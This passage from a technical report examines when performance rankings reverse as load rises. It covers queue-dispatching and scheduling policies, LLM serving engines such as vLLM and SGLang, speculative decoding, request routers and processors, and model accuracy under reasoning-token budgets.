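Relative Best and the cμ-rule also favour fast users, but they sometimes serve them while their connections are poor, which wastes capacity. Below 100% load, this waste determines the ranking because it can make the backlog grow when Score-Based would keep up. In overload, the backlog grows under every policy, and finishing many quick downloads improves performance more than avoiding the waste does.

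Potential Improvement has both advantages, so its curve doesn't cross the others. Its tie-breaking also helps below capacity. When Ayesta and colleagues replaced the tie-breaking rule with a coin toss, the average number of users rose by 29% at 80% utilisation and by 45% at 90%. The growth rates in the table were calculated for one set of numbers, so they show how a reversal can happen but not how common reversals are.

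### Capacity can depend on the policy

Capacity depended on the policy in both the wireless example and the semiconductor plant with two operators. It often does when servers differ in speed, too. Zhou and colleagues simulated five servers that each complete an average of one request per time slot and five that each complete ten, for a total capacity of 55 requests per slot. A policy that samples two servers at random picks two slow ones in 2/9 of cases and then has to use one of them. The slow servers can handle only 5 requests per slot between them, so their queues grow without limit once 2/9 of the arrival rate exceeds 5. The arrival rate at that point is 22.5 requests per slot, or 41% of total capacity.

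Join-the-idle-queue also wastes capacity here, because it sends half of its random assignments to slow servers, but it fell behind only above 90% utilisation. Its ranking reversed against a version of sampling two in which the dispatcher also remembers the three shortest queues from its previous sample. With arrivals in bursts, the mean response time at 70% utilisation was 5.1 time slots for join-the-idle-queue and 7.1 for sampling with memory. At 90%, it was 13.8 for sampling with memory and about 21,000 for join-the-idle-queue, a figure that shows only that join-the-idle-queue had passed its capacity.

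So a ranking from identical machines may not hold on mixed ones. Near capacity, plain sampling of two servers beats join-the-idle-queue on ten identical servers, but on these unequal servers it fails at a much lower load. *Throughput and Delay Optimality of Power-of-d Choices in Inhomogeneous Load Balancing Systems* (2020) works out which combinations of server speeds allow a sampling policy to use the full capacity. When the speeds are safely within those bounds, sampling performs as well as always joining the shortest queue in the heavy-traffic limit.

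Capacity may not be a single threshold, because a dispatching policy can fall behind at one arrival rate and keep up at a higher one. Luo and Zubeldia (2025), in *Load Balancing Policies in Heterogeneous Systems*, proved this for dispatchers that receive queue lengths only at intervals and send requests to servers of different speeds. They also derived a load below which a policy is certain to keep up. Above that load, a successful test at 80% of the servers' total speed would not guarantee that 70% is safe. They proved that such policies exist, not that operators commonly use them, and they give a condition under which there is a single threshold. Still, the result is a reason to test an unfamiliar policy at several loads instead of only the highest.

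### Policies that no rival overtakes

On a single server, the shortest-remaining-time policy has the lowest mean response time at every load. It always runs the request with the least work left, interrupting the current request if a shorter one arrives. Suppose one waiting request needs 1 second and another needs 10. Running the short one first delays the long one by 1 second and saves the short one 10 seconds, so swapping them improves any schedule that runs the long one first. The result holds for every possible sequence of arrivals, so changing the load cannot put another policy ahead on this measure, although the curves for two other policies can still cross.

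With several servers the guarantee is weaker. The natural extension runs the k requests with the least work left on k servers. Grosof, Scully and Harchol-Balter (2018), in *SRPT for Multiserver Systems*, compared it with shortest-remaining-time on one server that is k times as fast. The fast server does at least as well as any policy on k slower ones, because it can put its full speed into a single request when only one is left. The best k-server policy must therefore lie between the two:

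fast single server ≤ best policy on k servers ≤ shortest-remaining-time on k servers

where each term is a mean response time. Grosof and colleagues proved that the ratio of the outer two tends to 1 as ρ approaches 1. Intuitively, all k servers are then busy nearly all the time, so they do almost as much work as the fast one. The policy's percentage disadvantage against the best possible policy therefore vanishes near capacity.

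*Outperforming Multiserver SRPT at All Loads* (Grosof and Hurtado-Lange, 2025) presents a policy that beats multi-server shortest-remaining-time. In its example, two servers each work at speed ½, and three requests have 0.3, 0.4 and 10 units of work left. Multi-server shortest-remaining-time starts the two small requests, which finish at times 0.6 and 0.8. The large one starts at 0.6 and finishes at 20.6. The new policy starts the smallest and the largest, which finish at 0.6 and 20, and the middle one finishes at 1.4. The completion times add up to 22 under both policies, so their averages are equal if nothing else arrives. But the new policy uses the second server more fully, so it has less work left when the next request arrives. It does worse only if a request arrives before time 1.4, in which case it switches to a recovery mode that limits the extra delay.

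Grosof and Hurtado-Lange proved that making this exception in carefully chosen situations lowers the mean response time at every load, for every distribution of request sizes and for two or more servers. The ranking of these two policies therefore never reverses either. The result is consistent with the earlier theorem, which only requires the percentage improvement to shrink towards zero near capacity.

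The percentage gap between two policies can vanish as load approaches capacity while the gap in time stays large. Joining the shortest queue and sampling two are both heavy-traffic optimal on identical servers. With many servers at a fixed load they perform differently, but *Power-of-d Choices Load Balancing in the Sub-Halfin Whitt Regime* (2022) notes that they behave identically in the heavy-traffic limit. In Zhou and colleagues' simulation of ten servers, sampling two took 2.3 times as long as joining the shortest queue at 97% utilisation and 1.6 times as long at 99.5%, but the difference in time grew from 11 slots to 17.

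### What the guarantees assume

The theorems about shortest-remaining-time assume that the scheduler knows how much work each request needs and can interrupt a request without overhead. The multi-server results also assume that requests arrive at random and that any server can take over any request. The heavy-traffic theorem assumes that request sizes have finite variance.

A different policy may be best when these assumptions fail. If sizes are unknown, Grosof and colleagues show that serving the requests that have received the least service so far is optimal near capacity, provided that a request becomes less likely to finish soon the longer it has run. If the dispatcher knows the sizes but each server must take its requests in order of arrival, the two standard policies are to send each request to the server with the least work, or to reserve some servers for small requests and others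 for large ones. *Heavy-Traffic Optimal Size- and State-Aware Dispatching* (Xie, Grosof and Scully, 2024) reports that either policy can be worse than the other in heavy traffic. Xie and colleagues designed a policy that is optimal in heavy traffic, but found that a slight modification could make it much better at lower loads. This limits the practical value of all such theorems because, as they point out, real systems rarely run very near capacity.

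The guarantees also concern the mean. Suppose a 10-minute request and a 1-minute request reach a single server together, with the long one ahead in the queue. Under both first come, first served and shortest-remaining-time, the slower of the two takes 11 minutes. Now suppose that another 1-minute request arrives each minute until there have been ten short requests in total. Shortest-remaining-time keeps postponing the long request, which takes 20 minutes, while no request takes more than 11 under first come, first served. Shortest-remaining-time still has a much lower mean, at 2.7 minutes against 10.9. An operator who has promised to finish every request within 15 minutes should choose first come, first served at the heavier load, but could use either policy at the lighter load.

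Some policies come with guarantees for these other goals, and Grosof and Hurtado-Lange describe two for a single server. Nudge makes limited changes to first come, first served, and the share of requests that exceed any given delay is never larger than under first come, first served. The Fair Sojourn Protocol, which addresses fairness, runs requests in the order they would finish if all those present shared the server equally. No request finishes later than it would have with equal sharing, so the ranking of the protocol and equal sharing can't reverse on the mean or on the slowest requests at any load.

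### When to expect a crossing

An evaluator can often predict whether a crossing is possible before running a test by listing what each system does better and asking how load changes each advantage. Join-the-idle-queue is better at finding idle servers, which helps less as they become rare, while sampling two is better at avoiding long queues, which helps more as queues grow. Their curves are therefore likely to cross. When a nearby server is compared with a larger distant one, the nearby server's advantage in seconds stays the same as load rises, while the distant server's advantage grows.

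If one system has every advantage, more load can widen its lead but can't reverse the ranking. For example, a faster server stays ahead of a slower one that is otherwise identical, and no scheduling policy on a single server has a lower mean response time than shortest-remaining-time at any load. The ranking also stays the same if each system's advantage grows in proportion to the other's.

Even when each system has an advantage and load changes the balance between them, their performance curves may cross outside the range of loads used in practice. With 100 identical servers, join-the-idle-queue still performed better at 99.9% utilisation, and few operators would run servers closer to capacity than that.

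## Do AI serving systems change places under heavy request load?

Some do, but the clearest reversals are between settings of one engine rather than between rival engines. Speculative decoding, a technique meant to generate text faster, does so on a lightly loaded server but can slow down a busy one. In the most careful comparison of two engines, heavier load mainly turned a tie into a large gap, and the ranking reversed when prompts shared more text. Several other results look like reversals, but in those the systems rank differently on two measures at the same load.

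### How a serving engine works

A serving engine handles each request in two phases. During prefill, it processes the whole prompt and produces the first token of the answer. During decoding, it produces one token per step, and each new token depends on all the earlier ones. To avoid reprocessing the earlier tokens at every step, the engine stores intermediate results for each of them in a key-value (KV) cache in the graphics processor's memory.

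Prefill needs a lot of arithmetic. A decoding step needs little arithmetic per request, but the processor must read all the model's weights (its learned numbers) from memory each time. Engines therefore decode many requests in a batch, so one read of the weights produces a token for every request in it. With continuous batching, as *LLMRunner* explains, the engine can add a new request to the batch at any step instead of waiting for the whole batch to finish. A request waits in a queue if the cache has no room for it.

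Many requests begin with the same text, such as the instructions an AI agent sends with every call. With prefix caching, the engine keeps the results for that text and reuses them. When memory runs short, it deletes some of them and must recompute them if a later request needs them.

Time to first token includes prefill. Time per output token is the average gap between the tokens after the first. If the first of an answer's 101 tokens arrives after 2 seconds and the last after 12, the time to first token is 2 seconds and the time per output token is 0.1 seconds. Throughput is the number of tokens or requests the engine completes per second across all users. Goodput counts only the requests that meet their deadline or latency target.

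As in the overloaded job shop, response times usually cover only the work that finished. In *Scheduling the Unschedulable*, Yuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) simulated a language-model provider and varied the information available to the scheduler in front of it. In one setting with many long requests, giving the scheduler rough estimates of answer length cut the 95th-percentile response time from 49.9 to 47.4 seconds. But the share of requests completed also fell, from 97% to 89%, and goodput stayed at 0.8 requests a second.

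### vLLM and SGLang under rising load

Anwar and Keshvadi ran vLLM and SGLang 99 times, with 63,288 requests in total. Both engines served the 8-billion-parameter model Llama-3.1-8B on one NVIDIA L4 GPU. The requests imitated teams of AI agents and arrived in bursts of jobs. In each job, four workers waited for a planner's answer, and then an aggregator combined their results. A random seed fixed every arrival time and prompt, so both engines received identical streams. Each condition ran with three different seeds.

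The load test used 4,096-token prompts that shared 90% of their text. vLLM and SGLang had tied median times to first token at the two lowest rates, 0.30 and 0.72 requests a second. vLLM's median was 8.1 times SGLang's at 1.20 requests a second, and 36.4 times SGLang's (95% confidence interval 13.8 to 95.6) near saturation, at 1.68 requests a second.

SGLang and vLLM differed in both their caches and their default handling of prefills. Engineers often credit gaps like this to SGLang's cache, which can reuse a shared opening of any length, while vLLM reuses it only in blocks of 16 tokens. Separately from the cache, vLLM's default on this hardware was to run each prefill in one go, which stopped every answer already in progress until the prefill was done. SGLang used chunked prefill, which split long prefills into chunks of 2,048 tokens and decoded other requests alongside each chunk. Chunked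 prefill slightly delays the first token of the long request, but it raises capacity by keeping the processor busier.

Anwar and Keshvadi then turned on chunked prefill in vLLM, with the same chunk size, and repeated part of the experiment. The table shows vLLM's delays divided by SGLang's and SGLang's throughput divided by vLLM's, so a number above 1 always favours SGLang.

| Requests per second | Measure | Default settings | Matched settings |
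|---|---|---|---|
| 0.72 | Median time to first token | 1.09 | 0.95 |
| 0.72 | 95th-percentile time to first token | 8.10 | 2.44 |
| 1.68 | Median time to first token | 36.4 | 12.3 |
| 1.68 | 95th-percentile time to first token | 4.16 | 1.70 |
| 1.68 | Throughput | 1.22 | 1.046 |

One setting accounted for 78% of the gap in throughput between vLLM and SGLang at 1.68 requests a second, measured on a logarithmic scale, and for 30% of the gap in median delay. An operator who replaced vLLM with SGLang because of results with default settings could have gained most of the extra capacity by changing that setting in vLLM instead. But the change raised vLLM's time per output token from 112 to 125 milliseconds.

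The matched results come close to a reversal, but it is safer to read the one at 0.72 requests a second as a tie. SGLang was far ahead at 1.68 requests a second, while at 0.72 vLLM's median delay was 5% lower. That difference was statistically significant but too small to attribute to the engine. The two engines ran on different physical processors of the same type, and when the experimenters ran SGLang with unchanged settings on two separately built clusters, its delays differed between them by 0.5% to 11.7%.

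Both engines kept up with the work at 0.72 requests a second, so SGLang's better 95th percentile at that rate needs another explanation. Anwar and Keshvadi suspect the cause is the order in which the engines take waiting requests. vLLM takes them in order of arrival, while SGLang starts with the request that has the most text already cached, which usually needs the least prefill. This resembles the shortest-processing-time rule used in factories. Running SGLang in arrival order would test the idea, but they did not try this.

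### Why a small shortfall produced a large delay

With matched settings at 1.68 requests a second, SGLang completed 98.5% of the load and vLLM completed 94.2%. vLLM's throughput was only 4.4% lower, but its median time to first token was 12.3 times as long.

The difference comes from the backlog. Let Xₛ be SGLang's throughput and Xᵥ be vLLM's. Because SGLang kept up, Xₛ is roughly the rate at which requests arrived, so vLLM's queue grew by Xₛ − Xᵥ requests every second. A request that arrives t seconds into the test finds (Xₛ − Xᵥ)t requests ahead of it. vLLM works through them at rate Xᵥ, so the wait is

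w = (Xₛ − Xᵥ)t / Xᵥ

Let δ = 1 − Xᵥ/Xₛ be vLLM's shortfall. Then (Xₛ − Xᵥ)/Xᵥ equals δ/(1 − δ). If requests arrive for T seconds, the middle one arrives at about T/2 and waits

w ≈ δ/(1 − δ) · T/2

With δ = 0.044 and T = 600 seconds, the wait is 0.046 × 300, or 13.8 seconds. SGLang's median time to first token was just under 1 second. The same shortfall gives very different ratios if only the length of the test changes:

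| Length of test | Median wait from the backlog | Predicted ratio of vLLM's median to SGLang's |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 6.9 s | 8 |
| 10 minutes | 13.8 s | 15 |
| 20 minutes | 27.6 s | 30 |

A benchmark could therefore show one engine as 8 or 30 times as fast as another when their capacities differ by under 5%. The formula tends to overestimate the delay, because later requests wait for earlier answers. In the two matched runs where SGLang kept up, the predicted ratio was 13.1 and the measured ratio was 10.3. The formula applies only when one system is past its capacity and the other isn't.

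### The ranking reversed when prompts shared more text

In the load test, raising the load opened a gap between the systems but did not reverse their order. The order reversed in a different test, in which Anwar and Keshvadi held the load fixed and varied how much text the prompts shared. With 30% shared, vLLM's median time to first token was 1.53 times SGLang's. With 90% shared, it was 0.81 times SGLang's. Both differences were significant, and the order changed somewhere between 60% and 90%.

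SGLang lost its lead to vLLM as prompts shared more text, but the lead should have grown if SGLang's finer-grained cache explained it. Anwar and Keshvadi suggest that chunked prefill was responsible again. When prompts have little in common, vLLM must process long stretches of new text, and each one blocks other requests. When most of the prompt is already in the cache, little prefill remains and vLLM benefits from its lower scheduling overhead. They worked out this explanation after seeing the results and tested only the default settings, so the reversal might disappear if both engines used chunked prefill.

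The two tests together suggest that load reverses the ranking after all. The sharing test ran at only 0.072 requests a second, about 5% of vLLM's capacity, and one of its conditions had the same prompt length, shared text and default settings as the load test. From that load up to 1.68 requests a second, the ratios of the medians are 0.81, 0.87, 1.09, 8.1 and 36.4. The first significantly favours vLLM, and the last two significantly favour SGLang. Anwar and Keshvadi don't make this comparison, and each ratio comes from only three pairs of runs. The reversal matters little in practice, since few operators would choose an engine for its speed when a request arrives every 14 seconds.

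The experiment used old versions, vLLM 0.6.3 and SGLang 0.4.1, so these numbers should not be used to choose between current releases. vLLM's redesigned V1 engine turns on chunked prefill by default wherever it can, so the default settings no longer differ in that respect. The backlog formula doesn't depend on the version.

### How many requests to run at once

Engines usually limit how many requests they process together. With a higher limit, an engine produces more tokens each time it reads the model's weights, but each step takes longer and more requests have to share the cache.

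In *MAServeBench*, Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared limits of 64 and 128 requests for an 8-billion-parameter model on a Huawei processor. They set each deadline at 1.5 times the 95th-percentile task time under light load. When ordinary single-call tasks arrived at 1.2 a second, the heaviest load, the higher limit increased throughput in tokens per second by 14.6% but reduced the rate of tasks completed on time by 22.5%. Both figures are medians of three paired runs. The higher limit also increased throughput and reduced the on-time rate for tasks in which an agent repeatedly revises its work. It hardly changed the on-time rate for a mixture of seven kinds of task.

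This is a conflict between measures at one load, not a rank reversal. The better limit depends on whether an operator cares about tokens or deadlines. At light load the engine would rarely have more than 64 requests to process, so the two limits would probably tie.

Goodput can also hide differences under extreme load. Qiu and colleagues simulated jobs in which four agents analyse the same material, and compared running the analyses together with running them one after another. The table gives the median share of jobs that met the 362-second deadline in three paired runs, with 40 gigabytes of cache.

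| Jobs per minute | Analyses run together | Analyses run one after another |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 100% | 40% |
| 1.0 | 100% | 4% |
| 1.6 | 10% | 0% |
| 2.6 | 0% | 0% |

Running the analyses together was never worse, and it tied in the last row only because almost every job missed its deadline. At that load, increasing the cache from 16 to 40 gigabytes cut the 95th-percentile job time from 949 to 802 seconds when the analyses ran together, but goodput stayed near zero because both times were far beyond the deadline.

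### When the cache stops helping

A coding agent sends its whole history with every call, so prefix caching saves a lot of computation. But while the agent runs a command or a test between calls, the engine may delete the cached history to make room for another request, and then has to process it again on the next call. This problem, called cache thrashing, erases the advantage of prefix caching as the system fills up, much as join-the-idle-queue loses its advantage when idle servers become rare.

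In *Benchmarking LLM Serving Systems for Agentic AI Workloads with XPerf*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) measured this with vLLM 0.19.0, a much newer version than the one compared with SGLang. XPerf records the calls that real agents make and replays them, so every system is tested on the same work. At low request rates, vLLM found 91% of a coding agent's input in its cache. As the rate rose, that share fell below 4%, and vLLM processed up to 12% fewer input tokens per second than at a lighter load. Raising the rate from 3.4 to 4.5 tasks a minute increased the number of calls in progress by 83% but output by only 11%.

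The best number of simultaneous tasks therefore depends on how much an application relies on the cache. When Wang and colleagues raised the number of simultaneous coding tasks from 10 to 50, the rate of completed tasks fell by 35%. Thrashing could barely slow DeerFlow, an agent that researches questions on the web. Raising the number of simultaneous DeerFlow tasks from 4 to 36 increased the completion rate from 0.64 to 0.95 tasks a minute. The better choice between few and many simultaneous tasks reverses between the two applications, although the experiments didn't test the same pair of limits on both.

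DeerFlow's result depends partly on its prompts, which each started with the time. No two prompts had the same opening, so the engine could reuse less than 1% of the input. Without the timestamp, it could reuse around 30% at low request rates. Removing the timestamp would make DeerFlow more efficient at light load but might cause thrashing at heavy load.

### Which server should take the next request

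Large services run many copies of a model, and a router sends each request to one of them. Xiong, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *High-Throughput LLM inference on Heterogeneous Clusters* that the best router depended on the request rate. They ran one copy of an 8-billion-parameter model on four graphics processors and another on a single processor of the same type, then sent 4,000 requests at different rates. Their own router estimates how long each copy would take and adds a penalty that rises steeply as that copy's memory fills. A simpler router, weighted round robin, sends four times as many requests to the four-processor copy as to the other.

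| Requests per second | Router with the highest throughput |
|---|---|
| 8 | Xiong and colleagues' router |
| 16 | Xiong and colleagues' router |
| 24 | Weighted round robin |
| All 4,000 at once | Weighted round robin |

This may well be a true reversal, but the evidence is weak because the study gives no error margins. At 8 requests a second, the requests take over eight minutes to arrive, and two routers that both keep up will have almost the same throughput, so the lead at the lightest load may be too small to be meaningful. The paper's headline result, a 122.5% gain over plain round robin, comes from the test at 24 requests a second, where weighted round robin did even better than the paper's router. In a second test, with four copies on one machine and a fifth on a different type of processor, the paper's router was ahead across the rates tested.

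Other studies of routing found that the same router performed best at nearly every load. Wang and colleagues compared plain round robin with a cache-aware router, which sends an agent's calls back to the copy of the model that holds its history. With two copies, round robin reached 1.41 times the throughput of one copy, and the cache-aware router reached 1.88 times. With four copies, the cache-aware router's lead widened, at 3.61 times compared with 2.26 for round robin.

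Zhang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Simple is Better*, describe a router that Alibaba now uses for some of its traffic. For each server, the router multiplies the number of prompt tokens the server would still have to process by the number of requests it already has, then picks the server with the lowest product. Suppose a server with much of the prompt cached has 500 tokens left to process and 20 requests, while another has 4,000 tokens and 5 requests. The products are 10,000 and 20,000, so the first server gets the request. If the first server had more than 40 requests, the second would get it instead. The router thus gives up the benefit of the cache when the queue becomes too long, which helps explain why other routers don't overtake it as load rises.

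Zhang and colleagues' router generally stayed ahead of its rivals at every request rate in tests on 16 graphics processors with four recordings of real traffic, and the gaps between routers widened as load increased. There was again a trade-off between measures on one recording, where a rival that predicts delays by simulation had a 10% shorter time to first token, but Zhang and colleagues' router had a 30% shorter time per output token.

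Zhang and colleagues found a kind of traffic that removed the router's advantage. If 20% of requests begin with the same text and only one server in 16 has that text in its cache, the router can keep sending those requests to that server until it is overloaded. During such a burst in Alibaba's traffic, the router did no better than one that ignores caches. They added a check that compares how common each shared opening is with the number of servers that have it cached, and temporarily excludes the overloaded servers.

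Zhang and colleagues ran most of their tests at half the maximum request rate because, when a cluster nears capacity, Alibaba's service usually sends requests to another cluster or rejects them. A reversal near capacity matters more to an operator with only one cluster.

### Speculative decoding

In speculative decoding, a small model or another method that needs little compute drafts the next few tokens, and the large model checks them all in one step. The large model keeps the drafted tokens before the first one it rejects. If it accepts several, it has read its weights only once for all of them.

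A simple model shows why speculative decoding helps at light load and hurts at heavy load. Suppose a processor takes 8 milliseconds to read the weights and 0.05 milliseconds to do the arithmetic for each token. It does both at the same time, so a step takes as long as the slower of the two. For a single request, ordinary decoding takes 8 milliseconds per token. Now suppose drafting four tokens takes 2 milliseconds, checking them means processing five tokens per request, and each check yields three tokens on average. The check still takes 8 milliseconds, so drafting and checking take 10 milliseconds in total. That is 3.3 milliseconds per token, or 2.4 times as fast as ordinary decoding.

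With 160 requests in the batch, ordinary decoding still takes 8 milliseconds per token for each user. But a check now covers 800 tokens and takes 40 milliseconds, so with drafting each user waits 42 milliseconds for three tokens, or 14 milliseconds per token. Speculative decoding is now much slower than ordinary decoding. The two are equally fast at 88 requests. *Scaling LLM Speculative Decoding* (2025) gives the same explanation in general terms, which is that drafting can gain only from arithmetic capacity that would otherwise go unused, and a large batch leaves less of it.

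*AgentSpec* (2026) found the same pattern when testing two drafting methods for speculative decoding in vLLM, with a coding agent and an 8-billion-parameter model. With one request at a time, EAGLE-3 was over 2.5 times as fast as ordinary decoding, and SuffixDecoding was over 1.9 times as fast. When the batch limit was above 32 requests, speculative decoding was slower than ordinary decoding. This reversal is the most useful one for operators because they can turn speculative decoding on or off as load changes.

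*JS²* (2026) repeated the comparison with several models, draft lengths and processors. In every set-up, the gain shrank as the batch grew and eventually became a loss. This happened at a larger batch on an NVIDIA A100, a data-centre processor, than on an RTX 4090, a consumer one. The ranking of draft lengths also reversed, with longer drafts doing better in small batches and shorter drafts in larger ones. At the highest loads, drafting even a single token could slow the engine down.

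An operator can't read the crossover point for a live service directly off these results, because they are given in batch sizes, and a live service's batch size depends on how fast requests arrive and how long each one takes. *An Interpretable Latency Model for Speculative Decoding in LLM Serving* (2026) therefore varied the request rate in vLLM. According to the paper, most earlier evaluations used a single request or a fixed batch, and drafting can lose much of its benefit, or even slow the engine down, on a realistically busy server.

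The reversal doesn't always happen. *Efficient Speculative Decoding for Llama at Scale* (2025) found that the gain from speculative decoding shrank with batch size for Llama 4 Maverick, which has about 400 billion parameters, but for Llama 3.1 8B it was larger at large batch sizes than at small ones. One possible reason is the KV cache, which the simple model leaves out. The engine reads each request's cache separately, so with long prompts the processor may still be waiting for memory when the batch is large, and the arithmetic for checking drafts still adds almost no time.

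### Which processor is faster

In the same simple model, two processors could change places as the batch grows. Suppose processor A needs 8 milliseconds to read the weights and 0.05 milliseconds of arithmetic per token, as before. Processor B has slower memory but faster arithmetic, so it needs 12 milliseconds to read the weights and 0.025 milliseconds of arithmetic per token.

| Requests in the batch | Tokens per second per user, A | Tokens per second per user, B | Total tokens per second, A | Total tokens per second, B |
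|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 125 | 83 | 125 | 83 |
| 100 | 125 | 83 | 12,500 | 8,300 |
| 240 | 83 | 83 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| 400 | 50 | 83 | 20,000 | 33,300 |

Which processor is better depends on the speed the operator promises each user. Only A can give every user 100 tokens a second. If 50 tokens a second is enough, A can serve 400 users at once and B can serve 800. A benchmark that reports only the speed for one user, or only the highest total throughput, would show just one of these two advantages.

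*MAServeBench* reports a measured reversal between two processors, though for one calculation rather than a whole server. Qiu and colleagues timed a matrix multiplication that language models perform at every step, using 32 megabytes of weights and one token. NVIDIA's RTX PRO 5000 was 1.78 times as fast as its A800 when they repeated the calculation with the same weights, but the A800 was 1.50 times as fast as the RTX PRO 5000 when they cycled through eight different sets of weights.

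The RTX PRO 5000 has a 96-megabyte on-chip cache that could hold one set of weights, so it didn't need to read its main memory. The A800 has only a 40-megabyte cache and still had to fetch most of the weights each time. Eight sets take up 256 megabytes and fit in neither cache, so both processors had to read from main memory. The A800 can read its main memory at 2.04 terabytes a second and the RTX PRO 5000 at 1.34. The ratio of these speeds is 1.52, almost exactly the A800's lead.

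The test with eight sets is closer to real decoding, because a model has different weights in every layer and uses all of them for each token. A short benchmark that repeats one calculation could therefore lead someone to choose the wrong processor for a lightly loaded server. Heavily loaded servers need a separate test, because these measurements used a single token and large batches depend more on arithmetic.

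## Does the best model change when thinking time is limited?

It can, because a more accurate model that reasons at length may not have an answer ready when time runs out, and a quicker, weaker model then does better. This can happen even when each model has a fast processor to itself. The clearest reversals occur under tight token budgets and in games that continue while the model reasons. The ranking changes less when one model is much better than the rest, or when the limit is longer than the models need.

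### Four models at seven token budgets

Guedes de Souza and Panisson tested four models that anyone can download: LLaMA-3 8B, GPT-OSS 20B, Qwen-3 32B and LLaMA-3.3 70B. The number before the "B" in each name is the model's size in billions of weights. Each model answered the same 2,017 questions at seven token budgets, which doubled from 64 to 4,096, for a total of 56,476 answers. The questions came from GSM8K, GPQA-Diamond and MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems. A model that ran out of tokens before giving its final answer scored zero on that question.

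These are the shares of GSM8K questions that each model got right:

| Model | 256 tokens | 1,024 tokens | 4,096 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.3 70B | 62% | 76% | 78% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 49% | 92% | 95% |
| LLaMA-3 8B | 42% | 69% | 67% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 8% | 80% | 92% |

The first two rows show the reversal already discussed between LLaMA-3.3 70B and GPT-OSS 20B. GPT-OSS also led with 512 tokens, but that lead could be due to chance. Qwen-3 32B moved even further, from 55 percentage points behind LLaMA-3.3 with 256 tokens to 14 points ahead with 4,096.

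The evidence for a reversal is weaker on the other two benchmarks. On MATH-500, LLaMA-3.3 was significantly ahead with 256, 512 and 1,024 tokens. GPT-OSS led by 70.8% to 67.1% with 4,096 tokens, but that gap could easily be chance (p = 0.11), so the data show LLaMA-3.3's lead shrinking to a tie.

On GPQA-Diamond with 512 tokens, the smallest model, LLaMA-3 8B, came first with 21.2%. LLaMA-3.3 70B scored 13.6%, a difference that is just significant. With 1,024 tokens, LLaMA-3.3 70B was well ahead of all the others. This reversal shouldn't guide anyone's choice of model, because every model scored below 25% with 512 tokens, and guessing would score 25% on these four-option questions. GPT-OSS's two-question lead with 4,096 tokens is effectively a tie, as described earlier. The paper reports significant reversals on all three benchmarks, but among the leading models only the one on GSM8K is convincing.

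All four models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, so these scores are no guide to choosing a current one.

### Accuracy against finishing in time

A rough formula explains most of the GSM8K results. Let F(b) be the share of answers that a model finishes within b tokens, and let a be its accuracy on the answers it finishes. Then

score = F(b) × a

Suppose a concise model finishes every question within 512 tokens and gets 78% right, while a model that reasons for longer gets 95% right of those it finishes. The second model scores higher only if it finishes more than about 82% of the questions (0.78/0.95). This threshold is rough because models tend to finish the easy questions first, so their accuracy on finished questions isn't constant.

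Harder questions need longer reasoning, so the crossover point comes at a larger token budget. GPT-OSS overtook LLaMA-3.3 between 256 and 512 tokens on the school mathematics problems in GSM8K, but it was still 15 points behind with 1,024 tokens on the competition problems in MATH-500. A crossover point measured on school mathematics will therefore be too low for competition problems.

Guedes de Souza and Panisson also repeated some comparisons on only the questions that all four models had finished. On GSM8K with 4,096 tokens, GPT-OSS still led Qwen-3, by 95.9% to 93.2%. On MATH-500, GPT-OSS ranked first when unfinished answers counted as wrong, because it finished more often, but Qwen-3 ranked first, with 86.7%, on the questions that every model finished.

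These checks show which model is more accurate at a generous budget. They can't show that a reversal remains after truncated answers are excluded, because that would require comparing the models at a tight budget, where there are few questions that both finish. This hardly matters to someone with a hard limit, since an unfinished answer is useless whatever the reason. But the reversals are poor evidence that one model reasons better than another when both have few tokens.

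Every model had a prompt to show its complete reasoning, with no mention of the limit. Someone limited to 256 tokens would ask for a short answer, which might change the ranking.

The study also reports "overthinking", in which a model gets a question right with a small budget and wrong with a larger one. In 1,193 of these cases, the model had finished both answers. The larger budget is unlikely to have caused these errors, because the limit only cuts answers off. A model that finishes within 512 tokens should write the same answer when 4,096 are available. The experimenters used a setting meant to make answers repeatable, but online services can still return different answers to the same prompt. LLaMA-3 8B, which they ran through three providers, accounts for 712 of the 1,193 cases. Some of the apparent overthinking is probably variation between runs, and small differences in results between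 budgets may be too.

### Choosing a model for each question

If the best model depends on the budget, software could choose a model for each question. Guedes de Souza and Panisson built a router that does this. It uses the question's text and the token budget to estimate each model's chance of answering correctly, then sends the question to the model with the highest chance. They trained the router on the two mathematics benchmarks and tested it on GPQA-Diamond. The scores below are averages over all seven budgets.

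| How the model is chosen | Score |
|---|---|
| One model for each budget | 20.3% |
| Router that uses the budget | 22.9% |
| Always GPT-OSS 20B | 23.4% |
| Router that ignores the budget | 24.2% |
| Best possible choice for every question | 39.2% |

The paper's main result is that the router scored 2.7 points higher than the first row (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 4.4), but the first row is a weak baseline. With 1,024 tokens, it scored 27.8%, the same as GPT-OSS, while LLaMA-3.3 would have scored 40.9%. This is probably because it also based its choice of model on the mathematics questions, on which GPT-OSS did better overall at that budget. The router did slightly worse than always using GPT-OSS, and giving it information about the budget lowered its score further.

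When the experimenters trained and tested the router on the same benchmark, information about the budget did help, by 5.7 points on GSM8K, 3.0 on MATH-500 and 1.6 on GPQA-Diamond. Such a router could therefore help an operator who trains it on the kind of questions it will receive.

### Newer models and longer limits

*On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) tested six newer models, including Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen 3.6 Plus, with limits from about 1,000 to 32,000 tokens. The experimenters generated each answer once, with up to 256,000 tokens available, and worked out what each limit would have cut off. This avoids the variation between runs that complicates the older study. The models' accuracy fell at markedly different rates as the limit tightened, so two models with similar scores at the generous limit could swap ranks at a tighter one, while a model that starts far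 ahead may stay ahead.

Training can also change how well a model performs under a limit. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) compared CARE, a training method meant to save reasoning for the questions where it helps, with GRPO, a standard method. It tested models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion weights at limits from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens. At tight limits, CARE mostly did as well as GRPO or better. The gap tended to shrink as the limit grew, with little sign of a reversal. On one set of competition problems, CARE stayed ahead at all five limits for all three model sizes.

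Once a limit is longer than the answers, raising it further changes very little. *ReasonLab* (2026) found that, on multiple-choice questions, raising the reasoning limit from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens added only 0.5 to 2.1 points of accuracy across four families of models. Turning reasoning on raised GPT-5.4's accuracy by 12.7 points and Claude Sonnet 4's by 2.1, a difference large enough to change their order. Evaluators should therefore worry more about whether reasoning is on than about the exact limit.

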